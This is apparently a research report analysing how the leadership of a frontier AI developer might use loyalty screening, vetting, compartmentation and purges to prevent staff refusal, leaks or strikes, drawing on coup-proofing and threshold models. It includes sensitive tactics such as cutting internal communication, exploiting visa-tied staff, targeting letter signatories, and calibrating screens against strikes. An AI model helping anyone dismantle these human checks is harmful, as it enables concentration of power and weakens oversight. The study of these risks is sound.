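# Loyalty screening, vetting and purges as ways to prevent staff resistance at an AI developer

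## What loyalty screening is and why staff can resist

Loyalty screening means choosing, promoting or keeping staff by how likely they are to obey the leadership. A purge is a harsher form, in which leaders remove several people from an organisation because they think those people are disloyal. Rulers have used both on armies, police forces and civil services, often when they expected to give orders that some of their people would refuse. The leaders of a frontier AI developer, a company or state project that trains the most capable AI systems of its time, could use both too, but it is much less clear whether they would work there. Such a developer relies on specialists who are hard to replace, and it also has legitimate reasons to vet its staff, since its systems are worth stealing.

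### Why a leadership needs its staff

Even a dictator needs soldiers to apply force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, starts from the premise that this dependence spreads power through a society. The chief executive of an AI developer also depends on staff, who write and debug the training code, keep the computing clusters running, guard the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) and operate the finished product. An executive can order a model trained for some purpose but cannot train it alone, at least until AI can replace the staff, which is the change that worries Forethought.

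Staff resistance is refusal, delay, disclosure, strike or mass resignation by the people whose work a leadership needs. Some of these take more people than others. One person is enough to disclose a document. One engineer's refusal hinders the leadership little if a colleague will do the task instead, but a great deal if nobody else knows how. A strike needs many people, so anyone thinking of joining has to guess what the others will do. A person's joining threshold is the number of others who must already be resisting before that person joins. It depends partly on the outside option, meaning what a subordinate could expect if they left or if the leader fell. For example, an engineer who already has another job offer risks less by resisting early.

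### Google in 2018, OpenAI in 2023, and the letter of July 2026

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. Fortune (2018) reported that employees called on the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in an internal petition to cancel the contract and adopt a public, enforceable policy against ever building warfare technology. Nearly 4,000 employees had signed by May, according to Gizmodo (2018), and about a dozen resigned, the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Google's management then decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

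A dozen departures cannot have left Google short of engineers. Presumably its managers feared that more would follow, or disliked the publicity, and an outsider cannot separate the two. The victory did not last. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google removed the weapons pledge from its website in February 2025 and later agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees, and later around a thousand, signed a letter against the deal, but Google went ahead. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that organising inside the company had become harder. Google could also point to rivals that had accepted similar terms. The employees who spoke to her were mostly critics of the deal, so their explanation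 is one-sided, but a similar form of protest clearly had much less effect than it had eight years earlier.

The largest show of staff power at an AI company came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the three directors holding out reinstated him and resigned. The directors at first refused, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), but Altman was chief executive again by the end of that week (Hetzner, 2023).

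Microsoft gave the signatories somewhere else to work, which made their threat to leave believable. Many of them also held a financial stake in OpenAI that a collapse could have wiped out, and each new signature made it less attractive to be among the few who stayed. The board was under pressure from investors too. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* describes them working for Altman's return at the same time.

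In testimony at a 2026 trial, the former director Helen Toner attributed Altman's dismissal to a pattern of behaviour that included his "resistance of board oversight", as CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. At the same trial, Altman rejected testimony that depicted him as dishonest. Whoever was right, the directors believed that they were restraining a chief executive, and the staff helped to reinstate him. Toner and another director who had voted against him lost their seats. Employees who are expected to act as a check on an AI company's leadership may instead side with the person who most needs checking.

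The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was much milder. In it, employees of several competing developers warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not threaten to strike or quit. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) notes that they did not ask any company to slow down at that moment. She adds that senior executives also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies then endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

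So this was not staff resistance, and it is poor evidence of what employees would do against their leaders' wishes. It does show that large numbers of people at rival companies can agree on one text and sign it. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. Of these, 267 were anonymous, for reasons that are not public. The other 867 were named, and a list of employees who worry about the pace of their own industry would be useful to a leadership intent on loyalty screening.

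### The tools, in the order a person meets them

A hiring filter is any rule or habit by which recruiters turn applicants away. It draws the least attention of the tools because rejected applicants have no inside information to leak, no colleagues to rally, and often no idea why they were rejected. But recruiters have to predict behaviour from very little information, and a filter does nothing about existing staff.

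Some jobs require a security clearance, a government's formal permission to see classified information, which it can refuse or withdraw. Someone who loses a clearance loses access to that information but may keep their job and salary. If all their work is classified, they can no longer do any of it, so the loss amounts to removal. Because the government decides who holds a clearance, not the employer, a state can use clearances to control who does classified work at a private company.

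Access limits apply to staff who stay, usually through compartmentation, which gives each person only the information their own task needs. An engineer who sees only one component cannot object to the purpose of the whole system. Ordinary corporate silence can have some of the same effect. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal, because the company had never clearly announced it, and that some had not heard of the protest letter.

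Managers can also limit contact between employees. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Whatever the motive, this makes it harder for a person with doubts to learn how many others share them, and so to tell whether their joining threshold has been met.

Reassignment takes an employee away from the work where their refusal would matter, separates them from their team, and usually ends their access to the project's information. It provokes less reaction than dismissal, partly because a reassigned employee still has a job to lose.

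Dismissal removes a person and cuts off their access to new information, but they keep what they already know and may now have a reason to talk. The effect on remaining staff can be larger than this direct effect. If leadership dismisses three people, thirty others who saw it happen may stay quiet, which is called a chilling effect, or they may become angry instead.

A leadership that uses these tools to select for loyalty may have to accept less able people, a claim known as the loyalty-competence trade-off. Whether loyalty screening could be worthwhile for the leadership depends largely on how steep that trade-off is in AI research, where a handful of specialists may matter a great deal.

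### Loyalty to a person and loyalty to an institution

Employees can be loyal to a person, obeying an order because of who gave it. They can also be loyal to an institution or its rules, in which case they obey the leader as the holder of an office, and only within that office's authority. US military officers swear their oath to the Constitution rather than the president in an attempt to secure this second kind of loyalty.

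Employees loyal to the leader and employees loyal to the institution behave alike on an ordinary working day, since both do as their manager asks. They behave differently only when an order breaks the rules. The employee who believes most firmly in the institution may be the greatest obstacle to a leader who intends to give such an order. A screen for personal loyalty would remove employees like this, whom a well-run organisation should want to keep.

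It is hard to infer loyalty from behaviour. When OpenAI's board used its formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave with him. That looks like personal loyalty, but an employee could have signed the same letter in the belief that the directors were wrecking the company and only Altman's return would save it.

### Security vetting, and where it overlaps

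Security vetting checks whether a person can be trusted with secrets or sensitive systems, whatever their view of the leadership, and it meets a real need. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They argue that insiders are dangerous because they have legitimate access and understand the organisation's defences, and that the most dangerous are those recruited by a hostile state or criminal group. They describe the purpose of personnel security as ensuring that people with access deserve it and continue to deserve it.

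Security vetting is, in principle, clearly different from loyalty screening. For example, one candidate might dislike the chief executive but have kept every secret she was ever told, while another adores him but owes a great deal of money to a lender with ties to a foreign intelligence service. Security vetting should pass the first and stop the second, and loyalty screening would do the reverse.

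In practice, it is often hard to tell whether a company rejected a candidate for security reasons or to protect an executive from being reported. Suppose that a developer wants to hire an engineer who will have access to model weights, and an investigator asks her former manager whether she ever passed internal documents to an outsider. The manager replies that she once sent test results to a regulator because she thought the company was hiding a fault. A security officer has to weigh that answer, because she may send documents out again when she thinks it right, and her judgement may be worse next time. An executive who means to hide a fault of his own would see that she would probably report him. Either could reject her, and the recorded reason would be the same. Only a pattern over many decisions could reveal the purpose, for instance if the company kept rejecting people like her but overlooked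 dangerous debts and foreign ties among the chief executive's admirers.

Martin and Mercer's list of harmful insider acts includes leaking and sabotage along with fraud and espionage, so an employee who discloses an unlawful order to a journalist can be put in the same category as a spy. They also quote an older definition from the British government's personnel security authority, which was based on using access for "unauthorised purposes", and an organisation's leaders normally decide what is authorised. They add that many personnel security practices have limited empirical support. Much therefore depends on the judgement of whoever reads the file, who can favour obedient people without any written rule to do so. AI companies have already had disputes of this kind. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, it cited a breach of trust over sensitive information, while the researchers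 accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, as ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports.

### Coup-proofing, and why leaders act early

Coup-proofing means making it harder for a ruler's own armed forces or officials to remove him. A ruler may put relatives in command, move officers before they build a following, dismiss those he distrusts, or maintain a second force to balance the regular army, as Saddam Hussein did with Iraq's Republican Guard. A coup requires several people with access to force who trust one another enough to plan together, and each of these measures reduces that access or trust. Employees who refuse an order are not attempting a coup, since they are not trying to take power for themselves, but their leader has a similar problem. He depends on people who could act together against him, and he does not know which of them would.

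He has good reason to deal with it before a confrontation. Once people have refused the order, he still needs their work, even though he would like to be rid of them. If he dismissed them then, everyone else would also learn what the order was and who had objected. A year earlier, he could have presented the same departures as a reorganisation or a tightening of security, and the replacements would have had time to learn the job. OpenAI's directors, for example, had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they had done nothing beforehand to make sure that the staff would accept it. Within days they risked having almost nobody left to run the company.

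A leader who acts early has to guess who will refuse orders. Some people who would have obeyed lose their jobs, and some who will later refuse keep quiet and stay. A purge can also alarm the officers it was meant to control, and those who expect to be removed next have a reason to act against the leader first.

### What evidence could settle the question

No one appears to have measured what loyalty screening does inside a frontier AI developer, so the evidence has to come from other settings, each with its own weakness. Formal models give a precise account of when a leader should prefer a loyal subordinate to an able one, but the answer depends on the theorist's assumptions. Laboratory experiments can isolate what happens to a group after a few dissenters disappear, which is very hard to observe in the field, though the volunteers risk little. Cross-country data on dictatorships cover real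 purges with lives at stake. However, rulers choose when to purge, so a quiet period afterward may only mean that the ruler was already strong enough to carry one out.

Natural experiments, in which outside events largely decided who had to go, avoid part of that problem and allow researchers to estimate what an organisation lost. US government loyalty and clearance programmes since 1947 have operated in a democracy with courts and employee rights, so they are closer to the legal position of an American AI company than any dictatorship's purges are. Events at AI companies involve the kind of staff this report is about, but they are few and recent, and the parties dispute them. Armies differ most from companies, because an officer who falls out with his ruler can rarely join another army, whereas OpenAI's employees could have moved to Microsoft.

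## Models of the leader's choice between loyal and able staff

Economists and political scientists have used formal models to study when a ruler should prefer a loyal subordinate to an able one. These models are simplified situations in which each player has a few possible moves and picks the one that serves him best. Almost all of them concern dictators and their ministers or generals. Some theorists conclude that rulers do better with mediocre subordinates, and others that the trade-off between loyalty and competence is mostly an illusion. Much of the disagreement arises because theorists define ability differently and give the ruler different options besides choosing whom to appoint.

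### Why an able adviser is more dangerous

The political scientist Gehlbach calls "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in an autocracy. In the model, a dictator chooses how competent his vizier, or chief adviser, will be. An enemy then threatens the dictator, and the vizier either defends or betrays him. The vizier gains from betrayal only in some circumstances, and the key assumption is that a competent vizier is better at recognising them. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two economists wrote that competent subordinates tend to notice a leader's weaknesses and change sides.

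A stripped-down version of the reasoning fits in one line. The vizier betrays the dictator when

q × G − (1 − q) × P > W

where q is his estimate of the chance that betrayal succeeds, G is what he gains if it does, P is the punishment if it fails, and W is what he gets by staying loyal. Suppose that G and P are both 10 and W is 1. The dictator is in a weak position one time in three, when betrayal would succeed 80% of the time, and otherwise it would succeed only 5% of the time. A vizier who cannot tell the two situations apart knows only the average chance, 30%. He expects to lose 4 by betrayal, so he is always loyal. A vizier who can tell them apart expects to gain 6 whenever the dictator is weak, and betrays him then. The two men want exactly the same things, and the second is more dangerous only because he is better informed.

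The dictator therefore hires someone less competent, whom he can also pay less. He still avoids a complete fool, who would waste resources on enemies that posed no danger. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, object that competence in this model is unrelated to the ability to defeat the enemy. If a less competent vizier also made defeat more likely, the money saved on his pay would not seem worth the added risk.

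The idea carries over to AI research fairly well, because much of a good researcher's value lies in her judgement. For example, she might read training code and realise that a colleague was giving the model a concealed purpose, while a weaker engineer finished his part of the work without noticing. She could probably also judge better whether a regulator would believe her. But a developer hires her to find hidden faults in its models, and it can hardly hire someone with that skill who would miss the faults its executives put there.

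In a later model, Egorov and Sonin add repression. A leader who represses his opponents faces a smaller threat but has more to lose if he falls, presumably because they will want revenge. He then cares more about loyalty and less about competence, makes worse decisions, and has nobody around him who can stop them.

### Outside options

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) focuses on the subordinate's prospects instead of his judgement. In each period of the model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and his choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. He also has another job, such as running economic policy. Loyalty requires sacrifice, so he is loyal only to the extent that his own future depends on the dictator's.

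Suppose that his post is worth W to him, that his outside option if the dictator falls is worth O, and that some act of loyalty would raise the dictator's chance of survival by d. The act is worth its cost to him only if

d × (W − O) > cost

Suppose the post is worth 10. A crony with no other prospects might expect 1 after the dictator's fall, while a talented economist whom any successor would employ might expect 8. An act that raises the dictator's chance of survival by ten percentage points is worth 0.9 to the crony and 0.2 to the economist. If either would have to give up 0.5 to do it, only the crony will, even if the economist doesn't dislike the dictator.

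AI researchers are close to the extreme case, since rival developers would hire many of them immediately. For them, O is nearly as large as W, so they have little reason to do anything unpleasant to keep a particular chief executive in office. Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023 raised O for almost the whole company at once, and a similar offer could support a revolt against a chief executive.

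A leadership that wanted dependent staff could look for people with worse alternatives, such as an engineer whose visa is tied to her job or a manager whose skills are of little use elsewhere. It could also grant shares that employees forfeit if they leave early. Such shares widen the gap between W and O without sacrificing ability, so they partly avoid the trade-off. But they may not secure obedience, because a rival that badly wants an employee can compensate her for the shares she forfeits. Shares also tie employees to the value of the company rather than to its leader, which gives employees a financial reason to want him gone if he becomes a danger to the company.

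Good outside options can sometimes help a company's leaders, because a researcher who objects to an order can take another job instead of confronting them. But if three hundred researchers leave rather than three, the company may be unable to carry out the order.

### How the threat of removal changes effort and selection

A leader with thousands of subordinates cannot study each of them as he might study a close adviser. *Mass Purges* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2019) models a leader who faces a very large number of people, only some of whom share his aims (the committed). Each person privately knows whether he is committed and decides how hard to work on a project of his own. The leader sees only whether each project succeeds. He then removes some people, which does him some harm, and replaces them from a pool of newcomers.

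The leader sets in advance how much harm removal will do to a person, anything from a fine to deportation. In the basic version of the model, a subordinate's effort, which equals his chance of success, is

effort = v + k × (V + L)

where v is what he gains directly from success, k is the share of failures whom the leader removes, V is the value of still having his post in the next period, and L is the harm. Committed people gain more from success, so they work harder and fail less often. The leader can treat failure as a sign of weak commitment, and he removes people who failed before he touches anyone who succeeded. He makes mistakes in both directions, because some committed people are unlucky and some uncommitted ones do well.

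Harsher punishment always makes everyone work harder, and at first it also improves selection. Committed staff respond more strongly because they have more to lose, so those who still fail are more likely to be uncommitted, and the leader has more reason to remove them. Once he removes everyone who fails, further harshness raises everyone's effort by the same amount, and success becomes a poorer guide to who is committed.

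Suppose that half the staff are committed, and that committed people succeed 40% of the time and the others 10%. Then 80% of those who succeed are committed. If a harsher threat raises both rates by 40 points, to 80% and 50%, only about 62% of those who succeed are committed. Montagnes and Wolton quote Stalin making the same observation: "saboteurs disguise themselves by over-fulfilling the plan". If the newcomers are much better on average than the existing staff, a very harsh leader may start to remove even successful people.

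The results on effort depend on people being unable to leave. A Soviet party member could not escape a purge by joining a rival party, but an AI researcher who feels threatened can accept another offer, and the researchers with the best offers will probably go first. The results on selection are more worrying for a leadership that wants obedience, because an employee who does excellent work on ordinary projects may still refuse the order the leadership cares about most.

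Such a leadership might look for more direct evidence of dissent. Montagnes and Wolton note that Turkey's government came to choose some targets of its purge because they had criticised it or signed petitions. An AI company could use an open letter in the same way, but probably only once. After colleagues had lost their jobs for signing, other critics would stop signing, and a missing name would be very weak evidence of loyalty.

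A purge can also make a workforce worse on a trait the leader was not selecting for, or even on the one he was. *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?*, by Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath, models subordinates who may be honest or corrupt and, independently, loyal or disloyal. If the leader can easily detect corruption, nobody steals during the campaign, and the purge then always raises the proportion of corrupt people. An AI developer that removed staff in the name of security could have the same problem if the people who were real security risks behaved well while it was looking for them.

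### Models that dispute the trade-off

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and many of them have inferred that a ruler who fears his generals should prefer weak ones. McMahon and Slantchev argue that this leaves out the enemy threatening the ruler, which a general who seized power would then have to face himself.

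In their model, a ruler chooses a general, decides how able he should be, and gives him a certain quantity of military resources. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever is in charge afterwards faces the outside threat. The general stays loyal if

S × (C − b) ≤ c

where S is his chance of surviving the outside threat, C is the chance that a coup succeeds, b is what he already enjoys under the present ruler as a fraction of what a ruler enjoys, and c is the cost of attempting a coup. McMahon and Slantchev use 0.25 for b and 0.30 for c in their own illustrations. If a coup would succeed nine times in ten, the general attempts one only if his chance of surviving the outside threat is better than about 46%. A grave enough threat pushes the chance below that figure, and he stays loyal out of self-interest.

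In the model, the ruler should also always pick the most able general available. An army's strength is the general's ability multiplied by his resources, and resources cost the ruler money while ability is free. If the ruler fears an able general, he can give him fewer resources and still get the same strength as he would from a less able general with more, for less money. He should also favour generals from groups that do well under his rule, since they have less to gain from a coup.

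If the ruler knows how serious the outside threat is, he can set the general's resources so that a coup never happens, though this may leave the army too weak to resist the enemy. But if the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does, the ruler may overestimate it and give the general enough strength to make a coup worthwhile, or underestimate it and leave the country exposed.

As evidence, McMahon and Slantchev examined what happened to 27 senior Iraqi commanders after the Iran-Iraq war ended in 1988. If Saddam Hussein had tolerated able officers only because he was at war, we would expect him to have removed them once it ended. By 1990 or 1991, eleven had kept their posts and eight had been promoted. Two had retired, two had died, and four could not be traced. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept about three-quarters of those still living.

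The sample is small, as McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge, and covers only the two or three years after the war. Shih, Zhang and Liu, in *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, use the same ruler as an example of the opposite. They blame his appointment of incompetent loyalists for the collapse of Iraq's government and army within three weeks of the American-led invasion in 2003, though the strength of the invading force must have contributed a good deal.

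An AI company's leaders could apply the advice about resources by hiring the best researchers and restricting their access to model weights and computing power. The advice about threats transfers less well. A general normally cannot escape his country's enemy by changing jobs, but an engineer whose company is threatened by a rival can go and work for that rival. Fear of a competitor may therefore do little to keep staff loyal, though fear of a hostile foreign state might do more, since few staff would want to move there. McMahon and Slantchev assume that an able general has no better alternatives than a mediocre one, which removes the mechanism that Zakharov relies on.

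Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can fail its ruler either by staging a coup or by standing aside while a popular uprising or a rebellion removes him. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact because the new rulers need them too, which gives them little reason to fight for the old regime. Paine concludes that dictators fear able armies mainly for this reason, and that such an army will be loyal only against a radical movement that would destroy the whole elite, including the officers.

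Paine's earlier working paper, *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, compares a professional army with one built on personal ties to the dictator. Officers with personal ties expect to do badly under any other ruler, so they are more loyal and fight harder, which also makes them more effective at repressing ordinary opponents. Against such opponents, the ruler gives up nothing by choosing them. He faces a trade-off only when there is a strong revolutionary movement. He may then need the professionals, and he accepts a greater risk of a coup to get them.

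Staff resistance at a company is much more like an army standing aside than like a coup. Researchers who want to stop a chief executive may only need to do nothing while a board or a regulator removes him. Like a professional army, they can expect his successor to keep them on. But personal devotion makes up for a lack of skill more easily in an army breaking up a crowd than in a team training an AI system, where someone who tries very hard may still be unable to do the work.

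Shih and colleagues model a dictator and his lieutenant facing many crises. Some crises need a skill that the dictator lacks, and a severe one destroys the regime unless a highly skilled lieutenant deals with it. Nobody can tell how skilled a lieutenant is until he has handled a crisis. If he turns out to be mediocre, the dictator purges him at once and tries somebody else. When the regime's survival is at stake and the dictator can purge lieutenants, he always prefers the able one.

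The dictator then has a different problem, because each crisis that the lieutenant solves brings the lieutenant allies, knowledge and control over institutions. At first the lieutenant is too weak to challenge the dictator. Later they reach a point where neither can be sure of winning, but the lieutenant would be certain to win after one more crisis. Depending on how frequent and severe the crises are, the result may be a purge, a coup, a civil war or lasting peace. Peace can last even after the lieutenant is strong enough to win, provided that each still needs the other's skills.

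Shih and colleagues think their approach also applies to companies, and they mention Apple. Steve Jobs brought in John Sculley, a marketing expert from Pepsi-Cola, as chief executive. After several products failed, Sculley came to believe that Jobs was hurting the company, and Jobs left in 1985. At an AI developer, the equivalent of the lieutenant might be a research director who has repeatedly rescued training runs and whom most of the technical staff would follow if she left.

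### A worked example

Suppose a chief executive has to choose one of two deputies to run a secret project. He gains 100 if the project succeeds and the deputy stays loyal, and nothing otherwise. The able deputy has a 90% chance of succeeding and a 70% chance of staying loyal. The loyal deputy's chances are 60% and 95%. If success and loyalty are independent, the executive's expected gain is 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63 with the able deputy and 0.6 × 0.95 × 100 = 57 with the loyal one, so he should choose the able one. The table shows how changing these invented numbers affects his choice.

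| What changes | Able deputy | Loyal deputy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63 | 57 | Able |
| A rival courts the able deputy, whose loyalty falls to 60% | 54 | 57 | Loyal |
| The work gets easier, and the loyal deputy succeeds 70% of the time | 63 | 66.5 | Loyal |
| Betrayal costs the executive an extra 50 | 48 | 54.5 | Loyal |
| Betrayal costs 50, but he limits the able deputy's access, giving 80% success and 85% loyalty | 60.5 | 54.5 | Able |

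If the able deputy's loyalty falls by ten points, as Zakharov would expect if that deputy had a better outside option, the leader chooses the weaker deputy instead. The leader also switches if the work becomes easier, so AI that did part of the work could help the weaker deputy too.

The extra loss a leader suffers if betrayed may be the factor that matters most at an AI developer. Once that loss passes 24, the leader switches from the able candidate to the loyal one. An executive who gives only lawful orders might be embarrassed if his deputy talked to a journalist, but one who had ordered a crime could go to prison. Given the same two candidates, the first executive would choose the able deputy and the second the loyal one. If a company began to put visibly weaker people in its most sensitive posts, its leaders might expect to have something to hide, although ordinary favouritism would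 look much the same from outside.

The last row shows the option that McMahon and Slantchev emphasise, which is to keep the able deputy but limit her access. The executive does better this way than with the loyal deputy, even though betrayal would be harmful. This holds only if the limits do not reduce her chance of success too much. If they cut it to 70% instead of 80%, she would be worth 52, and he would go back to the loyal deputy.

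### Where a company differs from a dictatorship

Dictators in these models can punish people without a court's approval. An AI company can dismiss an employee and perhaps sue her, and she can sue back, so the threat behind its orders is much weaker. Courts can also make a leadership's promises more believable. Shih and colleagues find that dictators and lieutenants have less reason to attack each other if the loser can count on a tolerable retirement. A company can promise this in an enforceable severance contract. An executive who trusts the contract may leave quietly in a situation where a general would fight.

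Leaving is also much easier for an engineer than for the subordinates in these models. The general in McMahon and Slantchev's model has to choose between obedience and a coup that may kill him, and the subordinates in *Mass Purges* cannot resign. Leaders who take their ideas from these models could therefore overestimate how much obedience a threat will produce and underestimate how many good people it will drive away. Only measurement can show how much an organisation's performance suffers in practice.

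Several of the models also give the leader better information than a real executive has. McMahon and Slantchev's ruler knows exactly how able each general is and how much that general gains from the regime. They admit this does not fit Saddam at the start of his war with Iran, when he took membership of the ruling party as a sign of military skill. The leader in *Mass Purges* knows less, but he can at least observe success and failure. An AI executive who wants obedience has to predict how people would respond to an order that nobody has given yet. If he predicts badly, he gives up ability without getting loyalty in return. In the worked example, a less able deputy who seemed devoted but would stay loyal only 75% of the time would be worth 45, compared with 63 for the able deputy.

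These theorists also mostly study one adviser, general or lieutenant at a time. McMahon and Slantchev deliberately leave out how plotters organise a coup, and in Montagnes and Wolton's model, subordinates work on separate projects and never act together. An executive relying on these models might choose the right deputy for every post and still misjudge the staff as a whole, because whether one person refuses depends on how many others do.

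## How losing a few dissenters changes what the rest do

The sociologist Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), modeled how people affect one another when they have different thresholds, meaning how many others must join before they do. He applied the model mostly to riots but listed strikes as another use, and remarked that teachers without tenure should have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it.

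### The missing person at threshold 1

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window without encouragement, which is enough for the person at 1 to join. Two people are now rioting, so the person at 2 joins, and the process continues until all 100 have joined.

He then replaces the person at threshold 1 with a second person at threshold 2. One person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins in. The same thing happens if the person at threshold 1 leaves and isn't replaced. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

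The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of people acting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. Participation stops growing when F(r) = r. In the example, removing the person at threshold 60 stops the riot at 60 people, while removing the person at threshold 0 prevents it altogether. One removal can therefore matter a great deal or rather little, depending on where it leaves a gap.

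Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 25. When the thresholds were closely bunched around that average, hardly anyone was bold enough to start, and at most about six people rioted. Once the spread (standard deviation) passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. Dismissing the boldest staff removes many of the lowest thresholds and raises the average, so a group near the critical point could fall from almost total participation to a handful of people.

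Friendships also affect who joins. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of the 100 people are already rioting. If he counts everyone equally, he stays out. But if 20 of them are his friends, 15 of whom are rioting, and he gives friends twice the weight of strangers, he counts 52.5% of the crowd as rioting and joins. By the same logic, a manager might keep an engineer from refusing by moving her away from the colleagues she trusts, without dismissing anybody.

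A group can also stay quiet by chance, without anyone being removed. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, about half of them contain either nobody willing to act first or one such person whom nobody follows. A company that divides its staff into separate teams would presumably get some quiet teams in the same way, even if its employees were quite rebellious overall.

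Granovetter's model unrealistically assumes that each person joins at exactly their threshold. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets simulated people occasionally join too early, hold back or drop out by mistake, with an average error rate of about 3%. The simulations drew groups of 100 from a population at Granovetter's critical point. Without mistakes, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed to. With mistakes, practically all of them reached it within 25 rounds, because someone eventually filled the gap by joining too early. Groups of 1,000 needed only about ten rounds, but groups of ten remained unpredictable.

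If that is right, removing one or two pivotal people would rarely prevent a revolt in a large company where most staff were fairly willing to join. It could work much better in a secret project with ten engineers. However, the simulated people could join too early and drop out again without penalty. A real engineer who refuses an order alone may lose her job before anyone follows her, so staff at a company that quickly punishes early refusals might behave more like Granovetter's original crowd.

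### Why nobody knows the thresholds

A leader who knew everyone's threshold could prevent a strike with very few dismissals. But people have good reason to hide what they would do. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing a view in public that differs from the one held in private. *Now out of Never* uses this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. East Europeans who disliked their governments hid it, and so misled one another about how likely an uprising was to succeed. The governments looked invincible, yet opposition could grow very quickly once enough people lost their fear.

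An engineer who thinks an order is wrong could similarly conclude from her colleagues' silence that she is alone, and they could conclude the same from hers. The chief executive hears no objections and may believe he has none to worry about.

Loyalty screening makes it harder for a leader to tell who disagrees with him. After the first dismissals, people who used to object in meetings learn to keep quiet, as many US officials did during the loyalty investigations that began in 1947, so there is less evidence for a second round of screening than there was for the first.

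Preference falsification can also make resistance look stronger than it is. Some of the 747 OpenAI employees who signed the letter for Sam Altman's return in 2023 may have privately agreed with the board, so the letter is only a rough guide to what the signers would have done under another leader or over another issue.

Researchers can rarely test threshold models in advance. Granovetter's original article contained no empirical test, as Macy and Evtushenko point out. Slee (2012), who criticizes cascade models in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, writes that they became one of the strongest influences on the debate about the Arab Spring. Nobody had measured the thresholds beforehand, so it was easy to find a distribution that fitted each uprising afterwards. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tests Kuran's theory on simulated people, which can show that the argument is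 coherent but not that East Germans or engineers behave that way. The models are most useful as a warning that a quiet workforce may be close to revolt or far from it.

### An illustrative screen of 1,000 staff

Real leaders would probably give up on finding the person at threshold 1 and remove everyone who looked likely to resist. This example uses invented numbers to show what such a screen could achieve.

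A hypothetical company has 1,000 staff, 100 of whom would resist a certain order. Its loyalty screen catches 70% of the resisters and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The company removes everyone flagged, which means 70 resisters and 90 obedient people. Of the 840 who remain, 30 would resist, or about 3.6%.

If a strike needs 5% of staff to have any effect, it needed 50 people before the screen and had 100 available. Now it needs 42 and has only 30, so it would have no effect even though the leadership missed almost a third of the resisters.

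Disclosure works differently, because one person is enough. If each resister independently has a chance p of leaking the order, the chance of at least one leak among n resisters is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each resister independently has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 99% with 100 resisters and about 79% with 30. A leak is therefore still likely after a screen removes 70 of the 100. To get the chance below 10%, the leadership would have to remove at least 98.

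So screening seems to stop collective refusal more easily than it stops disclosure. The table shows how much that conclusion depends on the numbers by changing one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Resisters left | Can they strike? | Chance of a leak, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 of 840 | No | 99%, 79% |
| The screen catches only 50% of resisters | 50 of 860 | Yes | 99%, 92% |
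| The screen catches 90% of resisters | 10 of 820 | No | 99%, 40% |
| A strike needs only 3% of staff | 30 of 840 | Yes | 99%, 79% |
| Each resister's chance of leaking is 1% | 30 of 840 | No | 63%, 26% |
| Only a fifth of staff know of the order | 30 of 840 | No | 64%, 26% |

The screen has to catch about 57% of resisters to prevent the strike, but a leader who doesn't know the thresholds cannot tell whether it does. A strike might also need far fewer people if they all had the same rare skill. Twenty engineers missed by the screen might be enough if they were the only staff who could run a large training job.

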